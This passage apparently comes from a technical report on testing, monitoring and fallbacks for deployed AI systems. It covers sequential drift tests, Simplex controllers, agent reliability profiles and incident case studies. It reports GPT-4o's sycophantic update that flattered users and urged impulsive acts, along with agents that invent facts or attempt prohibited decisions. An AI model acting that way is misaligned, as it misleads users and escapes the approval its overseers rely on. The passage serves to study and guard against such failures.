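| 1 | 9 | about 1,230 patients |
| 2 | 81 | about 150 |
| 3 | 729 | about 19 |
| 5 | 59,049 | less than 1 |

With five decisions per patient, the new policy would choose the higher dose every time for 59% of patients, but the old policy did this for one patient in 100,000. There is a 90% chance that the 10,000 records contain no such patient, in which case the estimate leaves out the new policy's most common course of treatment. If they contain one, that patient's outcome largely determines the estimate. Old records are much more useful for judging small changes. If the new policy chose the higher dose 20% of the time, the records would be as informative as about 5,900 patients treated under the new policy, still with five decisions each.

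High-confidence evaluation approves a policy only if a lower limit on its estimated performance is good enough. For outcomes scored from 0 to 1, one simple method subtracts

b √( ln(1/δ) / (2n) )

from the estimate, where b is the largest weight and δ is the accepted risk of error. With 10,000 records and a δ of 5%, the deduction is 0.11 for one decision but 723 for five, which makes approval impossible. Analysts can cap the largest weights to reduce the deduction. As long as outcomes are never negative, a cap can only lower the expected estimate, so it errs on the side of caution. The method also requires the old policy's probabilities, which human doctors rarely record. It can mislead if the doctors acted on something that the records leave out, such as how ill a patient looked.

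Thomas, Castro da Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines*, build a safety test into the learning method itself. They call such methods Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's novels. The user defines a measure g that is above zero when the behaviour is unacceptable, and the method must satisfy

Pr( g(a(D)) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − δ,

where a(D) is whatever the method returns when it learns from data D. A typical version works as follows:

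1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to find a promising solution that seems likely to pass the safety test.
3. Use the second part to calculate an upper limit on g for that solution, with confidence 1 − δ.
4. Return the solution if the limit is zero or below. Otherwise, return "No Solution Found".

For example, a hospital might want a program that clears patients to go home, on condition that no more than 2% of those it clears need urgent care. In the second part of the data, the program clears 1,000 patients. If 12 of them needed urgent care, the 95% upper limit is about 1.9%, and the method returns the program. With 13, the limit is just over 2%, and the method returns none.

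Thomas and colleagues applied the approach to predicting students' grades and to insulin doses for simulated diabetes patients. A refusal may mean only that there is too little data to prove a good solution safe. The guarantee covers only the harm the user defined, in cases like those in the data. It also fails if a team keeps changing the settings and reusing the second part of the data until a solution passes.

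### Silent trials and staged release

In a silent trial, the system works on live cases while its outputs influence no decision. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022) describe in *The silent trial* how one such trial exposed a failure in a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction, before the faulty version could affect any child's care. In development, the model had a 90% chance of rating an obstructed kidney above an unobstructed one. On new patients in the silent trial, this fell to 50%, no better than chance. The patients' ages, the share of obstructions on each side of the body, and the image format had all changed. After corrections, the model scored between 85% and 91% on two further sets of silent-trial patients.

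The hospital group could run its scan ensemble silently in all eight hospitals for three months, which would cover about 250 urgent patients. An ensemble that misses 5% would miss about 12 of them, and one that misses 14% would miss 35. If the group decided beforehand to stop at 21 misses, it would stop the good ensemble less than 2% of the time and let the bad one continue less than 1% of the time. Doctors would still have to diagnose every patient, including those the ensemble did not flag.

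A silent trial can't show how doctors react to the output, because they never see it. The next stage is therefore a limited release in one hospital, which sees about 31 urgent patients in three months. A version that misses 14% of them instead of 5% would cause about three extra misses there, compared with about 22 if all eight hospitals used it. That is too few patients to confirm a low miss rate, but the release can show whether doctors ignore the system or rely on it too much. The group should decide in advance which results would let the next hospital join and which would end the release.

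### Minimum results for financial agents

In a September 2026 working draft, Hsu and colleagues propose that banks record tests like these in a standard document for each agent, called an Agent Reliability Profile. The profile is not yet an established standard. In it, the bank also records how independently the agent acts, in what setting, which actions it may and may not take, and which controls contain it. The bank sets minimum results, called floors, before the test runs. If the agent fails a safety floor, the bank can't issue the profile, however good the agent's average performance is.

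One example is an agent that examines alerts about possible financial crime. It may read customer data, draft a report and recommend a decision, but an analyst must approve the decision. It must not close a case, freeze an account or contact a customer. Its floors include zero attempts at prohibited decisions and zero invented facts in its reports. The profile expires after one month, or earlier if the model, the tools, the controls or the types of crime in scope change materially.

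The evidence for a profile can be at one of three levels. At the first, the bank only compiles its own documents and settings. At the second, it tests the agent in its own environment, and at the third, an independent assessor does so. The bank assigns a level to each of the four parts of the claim, and the lowest becomes the overall level. Independent tests of the controls therefore can't make up for an untested claim about how autonomously the agent acts.

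The proposal also calls for testing human approval. If analysts approve everything within seconds, the agent is in practice working without approval, whatever the settings require. Testers can add wrong but harmless proposals to the agent's and count how many the analysts catch. They need to add a fair number, because even 20 catches out of 20 can't rule out a miss rate of 14%.

The draft doesn't say how many times a bank should repeat a test, which is a serious gap. If the bank checked 60 reports and found no invented facts, it could conclude only that less than about 5% of the agent's reports contain them. An agent that writes 1,000 reports a month could still produce nearly 50 with invented facts. To support a limit of one in 1,000, the bank would need to check 2,995 reports and find no invented facts. At ten minutes per report, an analyst would need about 500 hours, and the bank would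 have to repeat the work every month when the profile expires.

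## Monitoring the system in use

A system that passes all 2,995 trials of a release test may still fail once in 1,000 cases, which would be about ten failures a month at 10,000 monthly cases. Drift can raise that number, so operators have to keep measuring the system for as long as they use it.

The methods for doing this are immature. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, reviewed them for the American standards institute NIST, which published the result as NIST AI 800-4. They drew on 87 papers and on three workshops in April and May 2025, with more than 200 participants. They argue that tests before release can't replace monitoring because most take place in controlled settings, and because AI systems can respond differently to the same input. They divide monitoring into six categories, which the hospital group could apply to its scan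 ensemble:

| Category | Question | Example for the scan ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does it still work as intended? | Share of urgent patients it misses |
| Operational | Does the service run steadily? | Delay before a doctor sees the result |
| Human factors | Is it clear and useful to people? | How often doctors overrule it |
| Security | Can it withstand attack and misuse? | Attempts to alter patient records |
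| Compliance | Does it follow the rules? | Who has access to the records |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it benefit people more widely? | Waiting times in different districts |

Run-to-run variation and drift belong mainly to the first category, where the workshop participants were more troubled by how to measure than by what to measure. They asked how to tell when a model has become stale and how far performance may fall before someone must act. Rao and colleagues describe best practices, validated methods and even shared terms as "nascent". Their report collects practitioners' problems but does not test any solutions, so it is better evidence of gaps in current practice than of which methods work.

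### Four signals and their delays

The best evidence that a system is failing is a confirmed bad outcome, but it may arrive late. Faster signals are less reliable.

| Signal | Example for the scan ensemble | Delay | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed outcomes | A patient returns with a bleed that the ensemble missed | Days to weeks | Patients who go to another hospital drop out of the count |
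| Human corrections | A doctor orders a scan that the ensemble did not recommend | Minutes to hours | Corrections also fall when doctors stop checking |
| Disagreement between models | The five members split three to two more often | Seconds | All five can be wrong together |
| Changes in inputs | More patients are over 80 | Seconds | Many changes are harmless, and some failures occur without any |

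Operators can partly make up for missing outcomes by having experts examine a random sample of cases, including those where the system raised no concern. The sample has to be random because people mostly report the failures they notice. Workshop participants told Rao and colleagues that automatic requests for feedback tend to get replies only from unhappy users.

For changes in inputs or outputs, *The Dice Roll Method* (2026) names two standard statistics. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test looks for the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, for example of patients' ages in spring and autumn. The Population Stability Index compares shares in categories:

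PSI = Σ (a_i − b_i) ln(a_i / b_i),

where b_i is the share of cases in category i at release and a_i is the share now. Suppose patients from a new clinic rise from 0.5% of all cases to 3%. The index is only 0.045, and analysts often ignore values below 0.1. If the ensemble fails on that clinic's records, a sixfold rise in dangerous cases would go unnoticed, so the hospitals should track small high-risk groups separately.

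Monitoring can also raise alarms about large changes that do no harm. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) points to a method that reduces these alarms by reacting only to shifts that worsen performance. The method still has to estimate performance before the outcomes are known, so operators should check its estimates against the outcomes when they arrive.

### A fixed set of cases, rerun on a schedule

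When failures increase, the operator needs to know whether the system or the world has changed. Rerunning a fixed set of test cases every night helps to tell which, because changes in the world don't affect those cases.

| Fixed cases | Live cases | Where to look first |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Worse | New kinds of case, or changes in how people use the system |
| Worse | Worse | The model, its software, settings or hardware |
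| Worse | Steady | A part of the system that few live cases have reached, or the grading |

Execution variation will change the score from night to night, so the team first needs to learn the normal range. Suppose a shop's refund agent handles between 176 and 182 of 200 past cases correctly in each of ten runs before release. A score of 179 the following month is normal, but a score of 168 should be investigated. The test cases must go through the same servers, instructions and software as customers' requests, at both busy and quiet hours.

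If a language model grades the system's answers, the grader can drift too. *Who Drifted* (2026) uses a fixed "anchor" set to check the grader, so that a team does not mistake a change in the grader for a change in the system.

Scheduled tests are especially important for a model that a company rents over the internet, because the provider may update it without notice. *AI Assurance* (2026) gives the example of a travel assistant instructed to recommend non-stop flights first. After an unannounced update, it sometimes fails to follow this instruction but produces no error message, so monitoring only errors and response times would miss the problem. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) estimates that such changes take between 24 hours and several weeks to detect.

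*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for unannounced changes in 189 hosted model services from ten providers. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers requested a single token from each service and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible tokens. They found 37 suspected changes in 29 services, about 15% of the total. Only the providers could confirm the changes, and two that replied declined to give details. A shift in probabilities also doesn't show whether the answers got worse. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) lists possible causes, including further training, compression and new hidden instructions, any of which might improve or damage a service. Such a cheap test is best used to decide when to run the full set of cases.

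### How long it takes to notice a rise in failures

Suppose the refund agent normally gets 1% of refunds wrong, and the rate rises to 2%. The number of checked cases needed to notice the rise is approximately

n = [ z_α √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z_β √(p₁(1 − p₁)) ]² / (p₁ − p₀)²,

where p₀ is the old failure rate and p₁ the new one. For a one-sided test with a 5% false-alarm rate, z_α is 1.645. For 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the rise, z_β is 0.842. The result is 792, or about 800 cases. If staff check 20 refunds a day, that takes 40 days.

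The shop would raise an alarm if at least 13 of the 800 refunds were wrong, when it expects eight. (Failures come in whole numbers, so the actual false-alarm rate is about 6%.) Larger rises are much easier to notice:

| Failure rate rises from 1% to | Cases needed | Days at 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | about 2,800 | 140 |
| 2% | about 800 | 40 |
| 3% | about 240 | 12 |
| 5% | about 75 | 4 |

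The last row is rough because the formula is less accurate when it expects only a handful of failures.

Suppose a shop's agent handles 1,000 refunds a day and its error rate rises by one percentage point. If staff check 20 refunds a day and need about 800 checks to detect the rise, collecting those cases takes 40 days, during which the agent makes about 400 extra mistakes. If staff need another 30 days to confirm whether a refund was right, the alarm comes on day 70. Checking 100 refunds a day would cut the 40 days to eight, but the 30-day wait would remain. A shop that can't tolerate 400 extra mistakes needs to check more cases, use faster signals, or limit what the agent may do without approval.

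### Why daily checks need a different test

The 5% false-alarm rate applies to a single test planned in advance. A team that runs a new 5% test on each day's cases has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm within 20 days (1 − 0.95²⁰), and should expect about 18 in a year. If the team instead retests a growing total, the checks overlap and false alarms accumulate more slowly. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) warns that daily checks at this level will almost certainly produce false alarms within a year, even if the model gets no worse.

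*Who Drifted* measured the effect of retesting for drift after every observation. On data without drift, an uncorrected test raised a false alarm in 75% of the sequences from one dataset and 67% from another. When there was a real change, some of the test's apparent detections came before it.

A sequential test avoids this by allowing for repeated checks from the start. The version in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) goes back to work by the statistician Abraham Wald in 1945. It keeps a running number M, which starts at 1 and changes after every case:

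M_new = M_old × (p₁ / p₀) if the case fails,

M_new = M_old × (1 − p₁) / (1 − p₀) if it succeeds.

With p₀ at 1% and p₁ at 2%, each failure doubles M and each success multiplies it by about 0.99. The alarm goes off when M reaches 1/α, which is 20 for a false-alarm rate of 5%. Five failures in the first 50 cases would set it off, since 2⁵ × 0.9899⁴⁵ is about 20.3.

The test works because M does not grow on average while the system is sound. At a failure rate of 1%, the average multiplier is 0.01 × 2 + 0.99 × (0.98 / 0.99), which is exactly 1. Ville's inequality shows that a non-negative quantity with this property has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the team watches it. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) proves that this bound holds even if the cases are not independent, as long as the next case's chance of failure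 never exceeds p₀, whatever happened before.

If the failure rate rises to 2% on the first day, the test needs about 830 cases on average to detect the rise, although the number varies widely. That is similar to the 800 cases for the single test, which misses one such rise in five. If the rate jumps to 5%, the test detects the rise after about 130 cases on average, so a team checking every day would learn of it within a week, rather than after the 40 days needed to collect the planned batch of 800.

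After a long good record, the test takes longer to detect a rise in failures. After 1,000 cases with the expected ten failures, M has fallen to about 0.04 and must rise from there to trigger an alarm. The shop could restart the test every quarter, but four tests at 5% each could produce a combined false-alarm rate of nearly 20% a year. Raising the alarm level from 20 to 80 keeps the yearly rate at or below 5% but slows detection.

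Lenders have a related problem, because a recession can raise the number of defaults without making a credit model any worse at telling risky loans from safe ones. *Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) applies a sequential test that takes each month's number of defaults as given and examines which borrowers defaulted. Suppose one borrower has odds of default of 1 to 9 and another has odds of 1 to 99. If exactly one of them defaults, the chance that it is the first is

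(1/9) / (1/9 + 1/99) = 92%.

If a recession triples both odds, the answer is still 92%. The test result therefore doesn't change in such a recession, but it does change when the scores no longer separate borrowers as they should. A lender still needs to watch the total number of defaults, because it can lose money even if its model ranks borrowers perfectly.

### When a hosted model gets worse although nobody changed it

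In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude language models began to complain about worse answers, although the models had not changed. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traced the problem to three overlapping faults in the systems that run the models.

| Fault | What varied | Reach |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error, from 5 August | Some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for very long texts | 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first, and 16% in the worst hour |
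| Wrong server setting, from 25 August | The software sometimes favoured absurd tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | Some requests to three models, for three to eight days |
| Compiler fault, from late August | A shortcut for finding the likeliest tokens sometimes returned wrong ones, but only at certain batch sizes and in certain configurations | Haiku 3.5, and possibly some requests to two other models |

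The routing error affected users unevenly. About 30% of people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message sent to the wrong servers. After one message went to a wrong server, the same user's later messages were likely to go there too, while other users noticed nothing.

The early stage would hardly have shown up in the average success rate. Suppose correctly routed requests succeed 90% of the time and misrouted ones 60%. If 0.8% of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by 0.24 percentage points, but the rate for a user stuck on the wrong server falls by 30. On a test of 500 tasks, chance alone moves the score by about 1.3 points.

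Anthropic gives several reasons why its tests missed the faults. The tests were too noisy, and Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms differed between hardware platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody at first connected them to a routine change in how the company spread requests across its servers. Anthropic has since developed more sensitive tests and promised to run them continuously on the servers that customers use. This is Anthropic's own account, and the company doesn't say how much worse the answers were.

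Quality problems occurred again in spring 2026, this time in the software around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes to Claude Code and related products. The changes did not affect customers who connected to the models directly.

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. It reversed this on 7 April after users complained.
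- On 26 March, a change meant to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, began deleting it on every later turn. Claude became forgetful and repetitive until a repair on 10 April.
- On 16 April, a new instruction told the model to keep its replies short. A broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop for two models, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The second fault got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. After Anthropic began investigating, it took more than a week to find the cause. The third fault got through weeks of testing because the tests were too narrow. Anthropic now plans to have more of its staff use the same version as the public, to test every change to the instructions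 on each model, and to release risky changes gradually.

Separate results for each type of hardware can reveal faults that the average hides. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine*, an investigation of OpenAI's programming agent, describes tests run on each type. These tests showed slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI then removed.

Some hidden changes are deliberate. According to Infobae's *Claude no sabotea el trabajo* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had secretly restricted some help with language-model research in June 2026, and withdrew the measure after two days. A customer's scheduled tests could detect such a change only if they included requests for that kind of help.

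### What to record

Investigators can't explain a failed run unless the system recorded what happened at the time. For an agent, the layers of variation that Hydari and Iqbal describe already call for the seed, settings, software versions, exact model inputs and tool results. Investigators also need:

1. One identifier for the whole run, which every component includes in its records, with the time of each step.
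2. The model's raw output, and the action that the control software extracted from it.
3. Every error, time-out and repeated attempt in a tool call.
4. The server region, hardware type and batch, where the provider reveals them.
5. Any approval or correction by a person, and the final outcome once someone knows it.

Suppose the refund agent pays a customer twice. The shop can see from its records that the first payment went through, but the payment service replied too late, so the control software tried again. Without a record of the late reply and the retry, the shop would see only two payments and might blame the model. It could then spend weeks rewriting the model's instructions without fixing the fault.

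The team should also keep complete records of successful runs, or at least of a random sample, because the cause of a fault often becomes clear only by comparison. For example, in InfoQ's (2026) account of that year's faults, the user Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 saved Claude Code sessions and found that the tool had shifted from researching a problem first to editing files straight away. Anthropic's explanation broadly matches the symptoms she described, though it doesn't confirm all her claims.

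The team must keep each run's records until after its outcome is known. If a bad loan takes 90 days to show, records deleted after 30 days can't help explain it. But long storage creates a privacy risk, which workshop participants also raised with Rao and colleagues. Encryption, restricted access and a fixed deletion date reduce that risk. To check whether the records are complete, the team can pick a random run each month and try to replay it using only its records.

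### Who acts on an alarm

Participants in the NIST workshops asked who is responsible for monitoring and who can act on what it finds. The operator has to settle this before release, with a name, a deputy and a deadline for each alarm. The hospital group might decide as follows:

| Alarm | Who responds | Deadline | What that person may do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A patient suffers serious harm after a miss | Senior doctor on duty | Immediately | Switch to the fallback |
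| The sequential test reaches its limit | Clinical lead | Same day | Switch to the fallback |
| The fixed cases get worse | Engineer on call | Same day | Restore the previous version |
| The inputs change | Data team | One week | Order extra checks by doctors |

The senior doctor must be able to stop the system without asking the people who built it or who depend on the money it saves. When a supplier runs the model, the hospital also needs a contact there who can investigate at short notice, and a contract that requires the supplier to warn it of any change.

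People stop responding if most alarms are false. Suppose each of the eight hospitals tracks ten measures. Daily tests at the 5% level would raise about 1,460 false alarms a year (80 × 365 × 0.05), or four a day. If the group instead ran one sequential test for each measure at each hospital, each with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm in a year, it should expect no more than four false alarms a year, few enough for the clinical lead to take every alarm seriously.

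## Preparing a fallback that works

The clinical lead can switch off the scan ensemble after an alarm only if a fallback is ready to take over. The right fallback depends on how quickly a failure causes harm and whether it is safe to do nothing.

| Fallback | Suits | Needs |
|---|---|---|
| A simpler controller takes over | Machines that can't just stop, such as ventilators and drones | Proof of the range in which it works, and an early switch |
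| A filter blocks or corrects single actions | Robots and software agents with clearly dangerous actions | A correct model of what each action does, or firm rules |
| A person decides | Loans, diagnoses and other decisions that can wait | Trained staff with time to spare |
| An earlier version returns | Software that got worse after an update | An old version that still works with today's data and tools |
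| The machine stops | Machines that do no harm when they stand still | A safe place to stop, and someone to restart or remove the machine |

Many systems need more than one fallback. The shop's refund agent could have a filter that blocks a second payment for the same order, staff who handle doubtful cases, and an earlier version to restore if an update goes wrong.

### The Simplex architecture

The Simplex architecture allows engineers to use a learned controller that nobody can prove safe. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three parts: a high-performance controller, a simpler high-assurance controller that guarantees safety, perhaps at some cost in performance, and a decision module that chooses between them. In a vehicle, they work as follows:

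1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as a speed and a steering angle.
2. The decision module predicts where that action would leave the vehicle.
3. It checks whether the simple controller could still keep the vehicle safe from there.
4. If so, the action goes ahead. If not, the simple controller takes over.
5. When the vehicle is well within the safe range again, the learned controller can resume.

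The third step is stricter than checking whether the vehicle is safe now. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state admissible if it breaks no safety limit, and recoverable if the simple controller can keep the system safe from then on. A car travelling at 15 m/s towards a wall 10 m away is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but that state is no longer recoverable.

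Suppose the simple controller brakes at 5 m/s², and 0.3 seconds pass between the decision to switch and the moment the brakes bite. The car needs

v² / (2a) + vt = 15² / (2 × 5) + 15 × 0.3 = 22.5 + 4.5 = 27 m,

where v is its speed, a the braking rate and t the delay. The switch must therefore come when the obstacle is at least 27 m away.

The real limit is a little higher than 27 m. If the decision module checks the distance every 0.1 seconds, the car can travel another 1.5 m between checks, which raises the limit to 28.5 m. The distributed Simplex paper describes this adjustment as a common technique, in which engineers shrink the recoverable range by the most the system's state can change in one time step. The learned controller might also be accelerating the car during the 0.3-second delay. At 3 m/s², that alone would raise the limit from 27 m to almost 30 m.

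Few machines have such a simple formula. A decision module can instead use reachability analysis, which calculates all the states the machine could reach in the next few moments. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the analysis as a basis for switching. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) lists its computing demands as a drawback for small real-time systems and describes methods that work out the switching rule in advance.

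The backup can have a simpler job than the learned controller. A car's backup only has to stop the car, which is far easier to verify than driving across a city. Where even that is too hard to prove, *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that checks during operation can replace the proof. Before each action, the backup plans an escape from the state the action would lead to. If the plan passes the check, the system stores it and takes the action; otherwise, the system carries out the last plan that passed. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands. The checks still depend on an accurate prediction of how the aircraft will move.

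Any version of Simplex also depends on its safety parts continuing to run. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee holds only if the decision module and the safety controller both run in every control cycle. An operating system fault that crashes either one removes the protection. Engineers can run both on a separate computer and design the brakes to engage when that computer's signal stops.

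### Blocking single actions

A filter leaves the learned controller in charge and changes only its dangerous actions. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) contrasts Simplex, which switches abruptly to a backup controller, with filters that correct an action gradually. With a filter, a robot can keep working near a hazard without handing full control to the backup. But a filter can also chatter, switching rapidly between correcting and not correcting, which is one reason some engineers prefer Simplex.

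In reinforcement learning, such a filter is called a shield. Before each action, the shield checks the action against a model of the environment. If the action could lead to a state from which the agent can no longer avoid harm, the shield replaces it with a safe action. The shield can also work during training, when an agent tries many actions at random. An agent trained this way may never learn to avoid the danger on its own, so engineers shouldn't remove the shield afterwards without testing the agent again.

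The shield's protection depends on how accurate its model is. Suppose a warehouse robot moves one square at a time near a loading dock, and the model assumes that it may slide one square further. The shield blocks moves towards the edge from the last two squares but allows them from the third. If the robot slides two squares further on a wet floor, a permitted move from the third square takes it over the edge.

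Errors in the model's probabilities do similar damage. If a shield allows only actions with at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accident, the risk over 1,000 actions is at most about 10%. If the model underestimates the danger tenfold, the risk can be as high as 63%. Engineers should therefore compare the model's predictions with what happens in use, and have the machine stop when the two diverge. A sudden rise in blocked actions is another warning that the agent or its surroundings have changed.

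Some filters need hardly any model. For example, a rule that prevents the refund agent from paying more than the original price works regardless of why the agent tries to overpay, as long as the price in the database is correct.

### Referring cases to a person

For decisions about people, the system can decide the clear cases and refer the others. It needs a signal to identify the doubtful cases, and its own confidence is one candidate.

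Rabanser and colleagues test a system's confidence in two ways. The first is calibration. A well-calibrated system succeeds on 80% of the cases for which it reports 80% confidence, for example. The second is discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure. Discrimination matters more for deciding which cases to refer. An agent that reports 90% confidence for every case and succeeds on 90% of them is perfectly calibrated, but no confidence threshold can separate its failures from its successes.

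Referring more cases to staff removes more of the system's mistakes, but it adds work and gives staff more chances to make mistakes. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 cases a day and gets 10 wrong. Staff spend six minutes on each referred case and get 2% of them wrong.

| Cases referred, least confident first | Agent's mistakes that remain | Staff time | Staff mistakes | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
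| 0 | 10 | 0 hours | 0 | 10 |
| 50 | 5 | 5 hours | 1 | 6 |
| 200 | 2 | 20 hours | 4 | 6 |
| 500 | 1 | 50 hours | 10 | 11 |

The first 50 referrals take five hours of work and prevent four mistakes. The next 150 take another 15 hours and prevent no more mistakes on balance, and referring half the cases is worse than referring none. A shop whose mistakes differ in cost should add up their costs instead of counting them. It also has to know its staff's error rate on referred cases, which are usually harder than average.

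Staff can get more cases just when the system is working poorly. If an unfamiliar product makes the agent flag 200 cases a day as uncertain instead of 50, staff with five hours to spare will have 20 hours of work. The shop has to decide in advance whether the cases they can't get to should wait, which is safer for refunds, or go back to the agent.

Disagreement between models is the other common signal. Lockfisch and colleagues cite earlier research in which two independently trained models disagree about as often as each is wrong, provided that the models' combined confidence matches their accuracy. The error rate then gives a rough forecast of how many cases people would have to decide. If two yes-or-no models are each wrong on 10% of cases, they should disagree on about 10%.

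By the same figures, the check misses half of each model's mistakes, and these reach the patient without any warning. The two models together give 20 wrong answers per 100 cases. Each disagreement contains exactly one wrong answer, so disagreements account for 10 of them. The other 10 come from five cases that both models get wrong. Lockfisch and colleagues did not study how referral affects doctors' decisions or patients' health.

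### Returning to an earlier version

An earlier version is an attractive fallback after a bad update because people already know how it behaves. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a return to an earlier version. On 25 April 2025, the company finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. The update made the model too agreeable. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

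Automated tests and a trial with a small number of users had given good results. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway, a decision it now calls wrong. The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night OpenAI changed the model's instructions, which quickly reduced the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours because the company wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new faults.

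Even a company with the old version at hand needed a day to restore it. If the refund agent starts getting 5% of 1,000 daily refunds wrong, it will make about 50 more mistakes during a day-long restoration. The shop needs a faster measure until then, such as holding all payments above a small amount. It must also find and correct the wrong refunds the agent has already made, since restoring an older version changes only future decisions.

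Rolling back an update also removes any improvements it made. The GPT-4o update combined several changes to how the model used feedback, memory and recent data, and OpenAI had judged each change beneficial on its own. Smaller updates make it easier to withdraw only the faulty part.

An old version can fail because the systems it relies on have changed. Suppose the shop has started recording prices in cents instead of dollars since the agent's last update. The previous version reads 4,500 as $4,500 and refunds that amount to a customer who returned a $45 pair of shoes. Whenever the shop changes a database or tool, it should run its fixed test cases on both the current and previous versions.

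### Late switches and ignored alarms

A switching point is correct only for the conditions assumed in its calculation. On a wet road where the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 42 m to stop instead of 27 m. If it switches at 27 m, it hits the obstacle at 34 km/h. If it switches at 27 m on a dry road but the delay is 0.6 seconds instead of 0.3, it hits the obstacle at 24 km/h.

It is better to measure the road's grip and adjust the switching distance than to set it at 42 m for all roads, which would often make the car brake for no reason in dry weather. If each switch also alerts an operator, the operator may get 100 false alerts for every real emergency and start dismissing them unread. Where the fallback is harmless and easy to reverse, it should start automatically, so that people are alerted only to cases that need their judgement.

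People can give the wrong answer even when they respond at once. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up children, with its lights flashing and stop arms out. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote agent in Michigan a request to confirm that this was a school bus with active signals. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Nobody was hurt.

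In this case the fallback turned a correct decision into an illegal one. Waymo told Senator Edward Markey in a letter that its cars can reject an agent's advice (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by the senator's staff, notes that this didn't happen here. A safer rule would let a single remote answer make the car more cautious, but require stronger evidence before the car passes a bus that its own sensors have flagged.

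People also get little practice when a system works well. If the refund agent refers only one case in 1,000 to a team of ten, each person handles one about every ten days. To keep them in practice, the shop can give each person a few ordinary refunds every day without showing them the refund agent's answer. Waymo trains its remote agents partly on recordings of real events and recertifies them every six months, according to the same letter. The investigators have not yet said why the agent in Michigan got it wrong.

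### When every unit needs help at once

Suppose an operator runs 1,000 vehicles, and each needs help once every ten hours. That makes 100 calls an hour. At three minutes each, the calls take 300 minutes of work, enough to occupy five people fully. Calls don't arrive evenly, so five people would soon have a growing queue. If calls arrive at random and ten people are on duty, about 4% of calls have to wait, according to a standard formula for telephone queues.

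If all 1,000 vehicles call within ten minutes, they create 3,000 minutes of work. Clearing it in those ten minutes would take 300 people, and the ten on duty would need five hours.

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but occasionally ask a person to confirm. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Their requests for confirmation came in a "concentrated spike", and late answers left some cars standing in streets that were already congested. Waymo eventually paused the service and told its cars to pull over.

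The consequences came out at a city hearing in March 2026. SFCTA, the county transportation authority, reports that people had to retrieve Waymo cars by hand at least 63 times. One car held up an ambulance for 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires, including the one at the substation. Waymo wouldn't say at the hearing how long its disabled cars had blocked traffic.

CBS News' *Waymo execs testify at San Francisco City Hall* adds that the mobile network failed too, so cars lost contact with the people meant to help them. Most pulled over and parked by themselves. City officials also struggled to reach the company until the mayor called personally. The same event therefore increased the need for help and cut off the means of getting it, which a calculation based on average demand would not predict.

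Nobody outside Waymo can check whether it had enough staff. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles in February 2026, or one for every 43. *Waymo's robotaxis froze when San Francisco's traffic lights went dark* (Jacobs) puts the company's fleet in the area at more than 800. If 800 cars each sent one request that took 30 seconds, 70 agents with no other work would finish in about six minutes. If each request took ten minutes, the agents would need almost two hours. Waymo says answers normally take seconds, but neither it nor the six other companies Markey's office asked have published how many requests their cars send.

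Waymo's main remedy is to give its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions with fewer requests to remote staff. This also removes some human checks under unusual conditions, so the cars' own decisions at dark signals need separate testing. Missy Cummings, a robotics researcher quoted in Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), wants companies to have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. That would help if one centre failed, but no company will keep 300 people on standby for an event that may happen once a year. Each vehicle therefore needs a default for when nobody replies. After a minute without an answer, for example, it could leave the junction and park where it blocks no one.

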